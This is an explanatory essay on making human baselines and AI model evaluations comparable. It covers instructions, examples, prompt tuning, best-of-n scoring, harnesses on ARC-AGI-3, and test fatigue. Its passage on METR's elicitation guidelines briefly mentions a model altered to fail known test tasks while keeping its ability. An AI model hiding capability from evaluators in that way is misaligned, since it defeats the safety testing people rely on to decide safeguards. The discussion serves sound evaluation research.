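Suppose a test-taker sees only this sentence: "The keys that the man near the cabinets hold are red." The researcher wants to know whether the test-taker notices that "hold" should be "holds". Without instructions, a person might read the sentence and wait for the next one, and a language model might continue the text. Neither response shows whether the test-taker could have found the mistake.

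An instruction such as "Is this sentence grammatical?" states the task. A solved example also shows what an answer looks like and what kind of mistake counts. Feedback lets a test-taker correct a misunderstanding, but only from the second question on. Someone who has none of these may do a different task well and score badly on the intended one, so working out which task is meant is an auxiliary demand.

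Psychologists routinely instruct and train their participants, while AI researchers often test models zero-shot. A researcher who follows the normal practice of both fields can easily give people much more help than the model.

### The dispute about nested sentences

In the sentence about the keys, one subject and its verb ("man" and "holds") sit inside another pair ("keys" and "are"). Many linguists consider the ability to process such nesting a hallmark of human language.

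Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested 61 Italian psychology students and a neural network trained to predict the next word of Italian text. The test used sentences with one subject-verb pair nested inside another, and both the students and the network had more trouble with the inner verb than with the outer one. When a phrase like "near the cabinets" separated the inner subject from its verb, the students still performed above chance, but the network got the verb form wrong more often than right.

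In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) then tested four sizes of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in English. The models made almost no mistakes on the inner verb when it came straight after its subject. When three extra words separated the two, the models scored below chance in one condition, where the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural, as in the sentence about the keys.

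The students and GPT-2 had taken very different tests.

| | Italian students | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Report errors in grammar or meaning | None |
| Practice | 40 sentences before each of two sessions | None |
| Feedback | "Good!" or "Too bad..." after every sentence | None |
| Presentation | One word every half-second | The text up to the verb |
| What counted as an error | Missing a wrong verb | Giving the wrong verb form a higher probability |

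In the Italian study, Lakretz and colleagues argued that the comparison was fair because the network had processed more text than children hear in their first three years, and because long nested sentences are rare for both. They compared the two sides' lifetime experience of language, but the students also learned about the task during the experiment.

Millière and Rathkopf describe how Lampinen objected to this mismatch and put a few examples in the prompt to make up for the students' training. He used two versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Lappin (2026) reports in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that the smaller one, given only two example sentences, did at least as well as people, and the larger one did better than people on almost all the nested structures. Both improved significantly with eight examples. The models also did well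 on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

Lampinen's result undermines the claim that people can handle these sentences and language models can't. It also shows that a model can score below chance because the test gives it no context, even though such a score looks like strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. Plenty of the text a language model learns from contains mistakes, so without context it won't necessarily predict careful grammar. Examples of correct sentences may make a correct continuation more likely.

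The result is weaker evidence of how much the examples contributed, because Chinchilla was newer and much larger than GPT-2, and some of the improvement may come from the change of model. The gain from two examples to eight is better evidence, because each model is compared with itself. The examples could also have taught the model something about nested sentences, beyond identifying the task. But the students had the same opportunity to learn, because their practice included every type of sentence in the experiment.

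The results also don't show that the models were better at grammar than people. Lappin cites an argument by Oh and Linzen that models do well on such tasks because they have perfect access to everything in the prompt, while people have to remember it. The students saw each word for a quarter of a second and couldn't look back. Lampinen removed a disadvantage for the models but not this one for the students. A fairer test of grammar might show people the whole sentence and let them read it for as long as they liked.

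### One question per person

Researchers could instead give neither side examples. This is harder with people, because they learn from every question they answer. Webson, Loo and colleagues dealt with this by giving each person only one test question (*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, 2023).

They wanted to check whether people do badly with irrelevant or misleading instructions, which Webson and Pavlick had only assumed in earlier work. Webson and Pavlick had found that models did about as well with such instructions as with useful ones, and took this as a sign that models don't use instructions as people do.

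The underlying task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, a passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, and the second sentence claims that a female rabbit is a buck. The correct answer is no. Participants saw the two sentences with one of four kinds of instruction:

- A useful instruction asked whether the second sentence followed from the first.
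- A misleading one asked something else, such as whether the two had many words in common. The researchers chose sentences for which the two tasks had opposite answers, so the answer revealed which task a person was doing.
- An irrelevant one was a stray remark, for instance that single-family zoning is bad for American cities.
- In the fourth condition, there was no instruction at all.

Webson and colleagues collected 597 responses on Mechanical Turk. They excluded 93 people who spent less than about 33 seconds on the test question and the four control questions after it, which left 504. When they put the fast responders back in, scores in every condition moved towards 50%, as one would expect from people who click at random, but the main pattern remained.

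People did well with useful instructions and nearly as well with irrelevant ones. With misleading instructions, they usually did what the instruction asked, so they scored badly on the underlying task. The table gives results for two of the instructions. All scores are for the underlying task, so a low score with the misleading instruction means that the test-taker followed it.

| Instruction | People | T0++ | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
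|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant: a complaint about inflections (changes in the form of words) | 79% | 83% | 83% | 67% | 75% |
| Misleading: "Does the above have the same meaning as" the second sentence? | 0% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

The models' differences in the first row amount to one or two of the 12 examples, so their success with an irrelevant instruction doesn't show that they differ from people. They differed from people only with misleading instructions, and even then GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did, although its results varied a lot with the wording. These models are now at least three years old, so their results are a poor guide to how well current models follow instructions, though the human results are less outdated.

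This design needs many people. The test had 194 combinations of sentences and instructions, so the 504 remaining participants gave an average of 2.6 answers for each. A model can answer all 194, with a fresh prompt each time.

Even then, people had read that each page would contain a yes-or-no question and that correct answers earned a bonus. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received a similar notice about the format, so this part was roughly matched. Some participants may also have brought habits from earlier language studies on the same website. In a pilot, 29 people who reported no such experience seemed to follow the instructions more closely than people in an unfiltered pilot, though the researchers called the results inconclusive.

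Webson and colleagues tried to make human responses "as zero-shot as possible", but they call this condition "perhaps even contrived" because people in the real world rarely get one instruction and one attempt, and most psychology experiments begin with practice trials. They agree with Lampinen that few-shot tests probably better reveal what a model can do, although the choice of examples then also affects the score.

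Their small few-shot pilot with undergraduates shows how much feedback can affect people's understanding of a task. Each student answered 32 questions under a single instruction. One was asked whether the second sentence paraphrased the first, but the feedback was based on whether it followed from the first. The student soon noticed that a sentence could leave out major details and still count as correct, and switched to the intended task. Another student with the same instruction but no feedback kept judging paraphrases and scored much lower. When the instruction asked about grammar but the feedback was about something else, one student worked out the real task and another stayed confused.

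These examples involve too few students to be more than illustrations, but they suggest that a person's score on an unclear test can depend on how they interpret the instruction at the first question and more on whether they can do the task by the thirtieth. If people in a human baseline get no feedback, their scores might depend on their interpretation throughout the test.

Asking each person only one question is the right way to test whether people or models do what an instruction literally asks. A zero-shot prompt also suits a claim about a product whose users will type a bare question. For a claim about ability, withholding instructions and practice from people matches the conditions by making the test worse for both people and models.

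### Turning people's instructions into a prompt

One way to give both sides the same instructions is to copy the human ones into the prompt. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) did almost exactly that in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*. Their test covered meaning beyond the literal words, such as irony, metaphor and polite lies. In one question, a woman points at a full bag of rubbish and asks her husband whether he is going out, and the test-taker must choose what she means. The human baseline came from 374 people.

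The instructions for people ended with "Please answer as quickly as possible." In the model prompt, Hu and colleagues replaced this with a sentence such as "The answer options are 1, 2, 3, or 4."

The original sentence asks people to give up some accuracy for speed. The models couldn't make that trade, because the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers, without letting it reason first. Keeping the sentence would have made the wording identical, but only people could have acted on it. The same sentence might make a current reasoning model reason less and score lower, which would be closer to its effect on people.

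The replacement has the opposite purpose, because stating the options helped give the models information that people already had. Most people who see four numbered options understand that they should choose one, whereas an early language model might have continued the text with anything.

The change may still have left people at a disadvantage, because they had been asked to hurry. Nobody took the test without that request, so its effect on the human baseline is unknown. Even a small effect could matter on the tasks where the largest models of 2022 came close to human accuracy. A researcher repeating the study could drop the request for people too, unless speed was part of what they were studying.

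Pictures and buttons also need to be translated into text for models. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), 50 people played a graphical game, while models received a text version with matching instructions. By the last game, the 46 people who finished all 100 had far more experience than instructions could provide, so a researcher would also have to decide whether to include the model's earlier games in its prompt.

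### The same examples and feedback for both sides

For some tasks, the examples are the evidence the test-taker has to reason from. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, used an experiment in which people had to work out the meaning of an invented word, such as "wudsy". Participants saw up to five objects at a time, chose the ones they thought were wudsy, and then learned the correct answers. The meaning was a rule such as "blue", "blue or small, but not both" or "the same shape as a yellow object".

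The researchers gave language models the same objects in the same order, described in words such as "medium blue rectangle". Each prompt listed the correct answers for all the earlier sets in place of feedback. Across 112 rules, with 25 sets each, people classified 77.4% of the objects correctly, Google's small Gemma-7B model 79.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 76.4%.

The averages were similar, but the results differed by type of rule. By the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 scored 98.7% on rules about an object's own features, while people scored 93.2%. On rules that could involve comparing objects, people scored 79.2% and GPT-4 scored 73.7%. The human figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers left out people who completed fewer than five sets or whose accuracy was far from the average for that rule.

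The amount of feedback has to match too. The older GPT-2 models could fit only 14 sets in a prompt, so Loo and colleagues compared them with people's results on the first 14 sets. People averaged 72.6% on those, almost 5 points below their average for all 25. Using the full human score would have made GPT-2 look worse because people had received more examples.

An earlier study by Ellis found that GPT-4 did much worse than people on the same task with the same objects. Loo and colleagues suggest that different prompts or updates to GPT-4 may explain the disagreement. If the prompts were responsible, researchers who give the same examples and feedback can still reach different conclusions because they wrote the prompt differently.

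Adding examples doesn't always help, either. *LittleLearner* (2026) tested a small model that had been taught only elementary-school material, using prompts that contained solved problems written in different styles. Compared with no examples, solutions in ordinary prose raised the model's score, but bare equations and answers without any working lowered it. None of the styles enabled the model to solve problems beyond the school years it had been taught, so the examples didn't make up for missing knowledge. A researcher who adds examples to make up for people's training should therefore check that they don't lower the model's score.

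### Longer instructions for people and models

Lappin describes a recent study by Ilinykh and colleagues in which people and five AI models wrote stories to go with sequences of film images. The models first received the same instructions that earlier researchers had given to people. Ilinykh and colleagues then wrote longer instructions, which required writers to attend to every image and encouraged more detail, and gave them to the models and to new human writers. They scored all the stories with a combined measure of coherence.

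| Writer | Original instructions | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| InternVL3 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32 | 0.38 |

The longer instructions helped Llama 4 Scout considerably and made most of the other models slightly worse. People's lead over the best model shrank from 0.05 to 0.02. The second group was made up of different people, so the small drop in people's scores may have nothing to do with the instructions.

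The new human writers came from Mechanical Turk, where a survey discussed earlier found signs of widespread AI use. But their stories were much less predictable than the models', by the researchers' measure, so it is unlikely that most of them simply copied from a chatbot.

People's lower score, 0.48, is still above the best score of any model, 0.46, so people would have ranked higher even if the researchers had given the longer instructions to only one side. This makes the ranking more convincing than one based on a single set of instructions, but it applies only to this measure of coherence and to models that newer ones have since replaced.

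## Prompt tuning, repeated attempts and other effort spent on one side

In the study of stories for film images, a researcher who suspected a problem with the instructions could have rewritten them and rerun all five models the same day. Testing people on each rewrite would have required a new group of writers. Because models are so easy to retest, a study can easily put weeks of work into the model's test conditions and one afternoon into the people's.

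Elicitation means getting a test-taker's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists ways to get more out of a model after training, such as better prompts, a Python interpreter, or several copies of the model that criticise each other's answers. The institute says such methods can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more computing power would. Most of these methods have a human counterpart.

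| What the effort improves | For a model | For a person |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Trying many prompts and keeping the best | Pilot tests that reveal which instructions people misread |
| Tools | A command line, code or web search | Familiar software and an interface that is easy to use |
| Memory | A harness that keeps notes or earlier reasoning | Paper, in addition to the person's own memory |
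| Thinking | A higher setting for reasoning effort | More time, including time to check answers |
| Attempts | Several answers, from which a checker picks one | A second try, or a panel of people |
| Preparation | Further training on similar tasks | Training and practice |

A researcher who tunes prompts, allows repeated attempts and makes other efforts for the model, but does nothing comparable for people, learns whether a model backed by engineers beats an unprepared person. If both sides get one attempt and no special preparation, the test shows how each performs when simply given the task.

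Trying many prompts can also raise a score through luck alone. Suppose an engineer tests 20 equally good prompts on the same 100 questions and reports the best result, and the model's true accuracy with each prompt is 50%. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, so if the 20 results varied independently, the best would average about 59%. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because the model answers the same questions every time and the results would be correlated. The engineer can avoid this inflation by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

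### Five attempts against one

Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right on one attempt and a person gets 60%. The person is 20 points ahead. The researcher then gives the model five attempts per question and counts a question as solved if any of them is right. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so

best-of-n score = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 40% chance of success on each attempt (p = 0.4) and five attempts (n = 5), the model's score is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. This puts it 32 points ahead of the person, although its chance of success on any single attempt hasn't changed.

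The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that every question is equally hard for the model. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions. If the model had an 80% chance on half of the questions and no chance on the rest, it would still average 40% on one attempt, but five attempts would raise its score only to 50%.

A user also needs a way to pick out the right answer. Programmers can often do this by running tests on each version of the code. On an exam, only the answer key can do this, and the user doesn't have it. Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions would get 76% under best-of-five, since 1 − 0.75^5 is 0.76. In the main example, if the checker found a right answer only 70% of the time when there was one, the model's 92% would fall to about 65%.

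People can have extra help too, for example by voting. If three people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%

The gain is small because a vote, unlike best-of-n, doesn't use the answer key. It would be smaller if the three people shared misconceptions. With more than two options it could be larger, because people who are wrong may choose different wrong answers. Voting can also lower scores. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote over three of the model's answers would reduce its score from 40% to 35%.

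| The model's attempts | The people's attempts | Model | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 40% | 60% | People 20 points ahead |
| Best of five | One | 92% | 60% | Model 32 ahead |
| Best of five | Majority vote of three | 92% | 65% | Model 27 ahead |
| Majority vote of three | Majority vote of three | 35% | 65% | People 30 ahead |
| Best of five | Best of five | 92% | 99% | People 7 ahead |

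The model is marked correct if any of its five attempts matches the answer key, while the panel has to settle on an answer without the key. The 92% and the 65% therefore aren't comparable, even though neither side relies on a single answer. For a claim about ability, the first, fourth and fifth rows are fair comparisons, and people lead in all of them. The second row can still matter to a firm that has a reliable checker and finds five model attempts cheaper than one attempt by a person.

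Headline figures often come from several attempts. Willison quotes OpenAI's result for GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, which tests the ability to work out what compiled programs do, as 99.2% within four attempts. If attempts at the same problem are independent, the average for a single attempt could be anywhere from about 70% to 99.2%, depending on how much the problems differ in difficulty. A human expert's score from one attempt would have to be compared with this single-attempt average, which is unknown.

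Best-of-n can raise human scores too. PaperBench used the best of three human attempts, and H-ARC counted a puzzle as solved if a person got it within three tries. The claim that humans solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3 is also about people as a group. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and only 145 of them (42%) completed all the levels.

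### Why risk tests push the model as hard as possible

Another reason why tests of misuse risk should show the model near its best is that underestimating it is usually a worse mistake than overestimating it. If an evaluator underestimates the model, a developer may release it without safeguards it needs, whereas an overestimate may lead to unnecessary safeguards.

In March 2024, METR published guidelines for this kind of testing that gave three reasons to measure more than a model's current performance. Someone who steals the model, or works at the company that made it, could train it further. After a wide release, many users would try different prompts and tools, and some would find better ones than the evaluator did. The developer might also have altered the model so that it fails the known test tasks but keeps most of the underlying ability.

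Under METR's guidelines, an evaluator first gives the model basic training in following instructions and the best available harness. The evaluator then works through the remaining failures on a set of development tasks before scoring the model on a separate test set. METR sorted failures by how easily someone could fix them. Failures are "spurious" if, for example, the model refuses to answer or waits for a reply from a user who doesn't exist. The evaluator should repair these even on the test set, or count the attempt as a success. Misunderstanding a difficult technical idea is a "real" failure, which the evaluator should try to reduce on the development tasks but has to accept in the final test. METR also described trade-offs, where a fix for one task may cause trouble on another. For example, a model that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens. The evaluator can treat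 trade-offs as either spurious or real.

Researchers rarely make corrections like these to human baselines. Suppose a person answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and types the right answers to another 10 into the wrong box. A normal baseline would be 60%, but METR's rule for spurious failures would make it 70%. So a score under the guidelines estimates what a model could do without trivial obstacles, while an ordinary human score includes the effect of those obstacles.

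The guidelines are now mostly of historical interest. METR released them as part of a "beta" collection, version 0.1, and said that it had not yet used this method for a full evaluation. It described the recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

By 2026, METR was making most of its time-horizon measurements with two general-purpose harnesses. With the simpler one, ReAct, the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats. With Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, others propose possible actions, and more copies rate the proposals before the harness carries out the best one. A single Triframe attempt therefore includes a sort of best-of-n at every step, with the model itself rating the options. A person who considers several moves before making one does something similar.

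METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether models perform better with their developers' own coding products. When the results were resampled many times, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with the ReAct harness in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with the Triframe harness in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

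These products are built for a user who checks in from time to time, so they may have an advantage in everyday work that the test couldn't show. GPT-5 in Codex ended many attempts by offering to do further work, although there was no user. METR also rescored some correct answers that the scoring program had rejected because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, the kind of repair it had recommended in 2024.

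Other organisations have since written their own rules. Under the AI Security Institute's protocol, researchers should set a baseline, run a pilot study and report negative as well as positive results. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the Code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model.

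An evaluator should put in no more effort than the likely misuser could. The Future of Life Institute notes that some tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks report best-of-five results. An expert who can recognise the one good answer among five might get the full benefit of the extra attempts. A beginner who can't tell them apart would get much less, unless trying all five was cheap and safe. Best-of-five results can therefore reasonably estimate the danger from an expert but overestimate the danger from a beginner.

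### GPT-6 Astra with and without its memory

Harnesses made little difference in METR's comparison but a very large difference on ARC-AGI-3, where players have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* objected that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves with short notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

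OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol again with two changes to the harness. The model kept its reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record grew too long, a process called compaction summarised it instead of cutting it off. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester had scored 48%. By that estimate, the changes closed about 25 of the 35 points between the model and the average tester. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but its next model showed an even larger effect in tests run by the benchmark's makers.

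*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reported results on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness kept Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and used compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
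| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best scores, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points when both use maximum effort and 45 when both use high effort. Choosing the best of the six Provider Adapter results makes little difference, because they are all within about 3 points of each other. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points more with the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. With no reasoning effort, it should have had little hidden reasoning to keep, so a fuller record of the game probably explains much of the gain.

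A person who plays one of these games remembers a minute later why they pushed a block to the left. They forget most of the exact moves but keep a general idea of what worked. The Provider Adapter gives a model something close to this kind of memory, whereas a model in the Standard harness has to write down anything it will need later. The human testers had no scratch pad, so the Standard harness also gives the model an aid they lacked. For claims about how well people and models learn a new game, the Provider Adapter seems the closer match, although a model's stored text can be much more exact than human memory.

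ARC Prize says it tries to use the same procedure for people and AI, so that neither benefits from extra information or context. It defends the Standard harness as a way to compare companies' models through the same simple interface, and believes that a future generally intelligent system should be able to solve the games under those conditions. These are good reasons to use the harness for ranking models, but they don't justify treating the 37.3% that Astra missed as a measure of how far it was behind people.

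The 99.9% means that Astra completed nearly every level in about as many actions as the median person who completed it, or fewer. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize doesn't count reasoning steps or tool calls as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. People could also stop and think, but their time on each game was limited.

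Mixing the two harnesses also makes comparisons between models misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a score from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The article also quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that settings and scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should say what changed.

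Some harnesses do much more than preserve memory. Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia, according to The Next Web. The system in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) scored 59.4% and 63.5% in two runs on the public games, partly by writing Python programs that searched for a route. ARC Prize tried Astra in a similar harness, and the model wrote its own maze solver for one game. ARC Prize said the results reflect the model and its tools together. A person would need a computer and some programming skill for an equivalent test.

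### Equal effort, best effort or ordinary use

Researchers could try to settle these disputes by spending equal effort on both sides. Equal numbers of attempts are easy to arrange. For example, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* compares a person's first run on a game with the AI's first run. Other kinds of effort have no common unit, and matching them by money gives odd results. Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game before bonuses. For the same money, ARC Prize could have paid 26 people to try each game, but it would still have had to decide whether to report their average or best score.

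Another rule is to get the best performance from both sides. This suits the claim that a model can or can't do something that people can, because nobody can blame a failure on careless testing. But the search for a better prompt or harness can go on indefinitely. In its 2024 guidelines, METR asked evaluators to declare only that they knew of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. For people, getting the best performance might take weeks of paid training, which few baseline studies could afford. A researcher who aims for the best from both sides may therefore get much closer to it with the model. As with the models' extra training examples on GLUE, this imbalance matters little if the model still loses, but if it wins, the researcher can't tell how much of its lead came from the tuning.

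Under the third rule, each side works as it ordinarily would. OpenAI recommends a similar approach for models, asking evaluators to use the same settings as its own products. The result is useful to someone deciding whether to use the product, but it can change with the next software update. METR's experience with Codex also suggests that a product's usual settings don't always get a model's best performance. The rule has to apply to people too, so they should be allowed to take notes and check their work as they ordinarily do.

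For claims about ability, it is probably most defensible to use separate practice questions to remove accidental obstacles on both sides, then give each side one attempt at the real test. On ARC-AGI-3, that would favour the Provider Adapter over the Standard harness, because the model loses its plan after every move under the Standard harness, which is an accidental obstacle. It would also mean giving people a pencil and paper, since the model can write notes. ARC Prize's testers had neither, so nobody knows how many more of them would have finished with both.

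## Long sessions and partial question sets

A person could need weeks to complete a benchmark with thousands of questions that a model might finish in an afternoon. *MMPB* (2025), which tests what models can do with pictures of a particular person, animal or object, has 10,017 questions. At one minute each, they would take a person about 167 hours, or four working weeks. The researchers thought this would take too long and that fatigue would bias the results, so they gave people only a sample of the questions.

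Researchers who want a human baseline for a large benchmark can ask people to work for hours, but the later answers may be worse than the earlier ones. They can instead use item subsampling, where people answer only some of the questions, but then the human score depends on which questions they get. Many studies do some of both.

### Why the ninetieth answer may be worse than the first

Suppose a bookkeeper gets question 90 of a tax test wrong but would have got it right as question 1. This is a position effect, which means the chance of a correct answer depends on where the question comes in the test.

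Fatigue is one possible cause. *Prolonged theoretical classes impact students' perceptions* defines mental fatigue as a state that arises during long, demanding mental activity and makes people feel tired, perform worse, or both. A tired bookkeeper misreads a figure despite trying, whereas one who has lost motivation picks an answer quickly to finish the test, even though they could work it out. Practice has the opposite effect, and *The Prediction of Students' Academic Performance With Fluid Intelligence* mentions evidence that position effects in intelligence tests come from learning during the test.

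A researcher could separate fatigue from loss of motivation by randomly giving some participants a rest halfway through and others a bonus for correct answers, then checking which group's accuracy recovers. The rest should help people who are tired, and the bonus should help those who have stopped caring.

Loss of motivation seems to matter. Investment Executive describes a Bank of Canada study that randomly varied where financial literacy questions appeared in a survey. People were more likely to answer "don't know" when the questions came at the end. In *Test-Taking Motivation in Education Students*, students did a mock exam and a set of ability tasks in one of two orders. Those who started with the mock exam reported less effort as the session went on and saw the test as less important. Task order affected how effort changed, so time spent working can't fully explain the change.

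Response times can also reveal low effort, because someone who answers a long question in two seconds can't have read it. *Student, school, and country differences in sustained test-taking effort* (Debeer, Buchholz and colleagues, 2014) cites findings that a question's position is one of the best predictors of such rapid guesses. Counting rapid guesses misses people who read every question but think less carefully about it. Some researchers remove unmotivated people from the results, which raises the average score. This correction is fair only if effort is unrelated to ability.

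### How a small decline adds up

A simple model of the decline uses log-odds. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and log-odds of 1 mean about 73%. Suppose the log-odds start at b and fall by a fixed amount g with every question. After n questions,

log-odds = b − g × n

and the chance of a correct answer is

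p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b − g × n))

If b is 1 and g is 0.01, the log-odds are 0.4 after 60 questions, so accuracy has fallen from 73% to 60%. Average accuracy over the session falls less, because it includes the early answers people gave before they tired.

| Length of session | Accuracy at the end | Average over the session |
|---|---|---|
| 20 questions | 69% | 71% |
| 60 questions | 60% | 67% |
| 120 questions | 45% | 60% |

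A model that scores 65% would be 2 percentage points behind people who answer 60 questions but 5 points ahead of the same people if they answer 120, even if the questions are equally hard throughout.

Debeer and colleagues use a fuller version of the model:

log-odds = θ − β + (γ + δ)(k − 1)

Here θ is the person's ability, β is the question's difficulty and k is its position in the test. γ is the average change per position, and δ is the person's own change minus that average. Someone with a large enough positive δ improves during the test.

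To estimate such a model, researchers need the same questions to appear in different positions for different people. If everyone gets the questions in the same order, a low score on the last ten could mean that people were tired or that those ten questions were hard.

### The same question early and late

Debeer and colleagues applied their model to 467,819 students from 65 countries in the 2009 reading assessment of PISA, an international study of 15-year-olds. Each student had four half-hour blocks of questions, and the same block came first for some students and last for others. They estimated that an average student had a 50% chance of answering an average question correctly in the first block and about a 38% chance in the last. The drop was 7 percentage points in Finland and 20 in Greece.

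Blocks averaged about 17 questions, so the result corresponds to a g of about 0.01, the value in the table above. Roughly a fifth of the students held steady or improved. The researchers left out questions that students hadn't reached, so unfinished tests don't explain the decline, although hurrying might.

Many PISA students may have stopped trying because their scores have no consequences for them, but accuracy also falls when people have strong reasons to do well. *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (Reyes, 2023) used the college admission exam records of 15 million Brazilian students, who had received the questions in different orders. They were 7.1 percentage points more likely to get a question right at the start of the day than at the end, a large difference given that they got only 34.3% right on average. *Does the structure of the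 test affect the performance of students?* found that placing a question later in the mathematics part of Brazil's national secondary school exam lowered the share of correct answers by up to 18%, and that this affected strong students as well as weak ones. Some of these students may also have been running out of time.

The effect also varies between questions, so a single value of g is only an average. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* reports that when a GRE question was moved from early to late, the change in the share of correct answers ranged from a fall of 17 percentage points to a rise of 3.

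*Effect of Fatigue and Item Order On Students' Performance* (Hamamoto Filho, Bremers and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller decline. It gave 3,985 Brazilian medical students the same 120 questions, in forward order if the last digit of their document number was odd and in reverse order if it was even. The students had four hours, could take a break when they liked and couldn't return to earlier questions. Each group generally did better than the other on the questions it saw early. The published odds ratios imply a g of about 0.001 to 0.002. At that rate, someone who started at 73% would get about 71% after 60 questions.

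The two groups had similar total scores, and Hamamoto Filho and colleagues conclude that the effect was too weak to change overall scores substantially. However, both groups answered 120 questions, so fatigue could have lowered both totals equally. To measure how much a long test lowers scores, the researchers would have needed another group that took a shorter one. They also couldn't separate fatigue from loss of motivation, because they didn't record response times or ask students how tired they were.

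### Longer sessions and breaks

Experiments that lengthen the whole test session often find no drop in scores. In *Test length and cognitive fatigue*, Ackerman and Kanfer (2009) had 239 first-year university students each take versions of the SAT lasting 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 hours. They varied the order of the three sessions so that practice shouldn't favour any one length. Students felt more tired the longer they worked, but they scored higher in the longer sessions. The average scores, from the shortest test to the longest, were 1,209, 1,222 and 1,237 out of 1,600 (Time, 2009).

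Ackerman suggested to the magazine that people may respond to tiredness by trying harder. These students had a reason to, because they could earn a cash bonus by beating their high school SAT score. All of them had already got into college, so the result may not apply to people who find such tests much harder. The College Board, which sponsors the SAT, funded the study, though Ackerman said the university owned the data and had the right to publish regardless of the results. He called it an open question whether people would do worse over eight hours or more with a lunch break.

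Two other studies found no harm from longer tests, but both are weaker evidence. Liu, Allspach and colleagues (2004), in *A Study of Fatigue Effects from the New SAT*, randomly assigned 97 people to three groups to test the effect of adding a writing section. They concluded that the longer test might make people feel tired but didn't affect their performance. With about 32 people per group, the study could easily have missed a small loss. In *Investigating the Effects of Exam Length on Performance and Cognitive Fatigue*, biology students who spent an average of 125 minutes on their exams did as well on the second 50 questions as on the first 50, and on one exam they did better. But comparing the two halves of a test can't separate fatigue from a difference in difficulty.

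In *Cognitive fatigue influences students' performance on standardized tests*, Sievertsen, Gino and Piovesan (2016) analysed about two million tests taken by Danish schoolchildren and found that tiredness lowers scores. Class timetables and computer availability determined when children took a test, so the time of day was close to random. Scores fell by 0.9% of a standard deviation for every hour later in the day and rose by 1.7% of a standard deviation after a break of 20 to 30 minutes.

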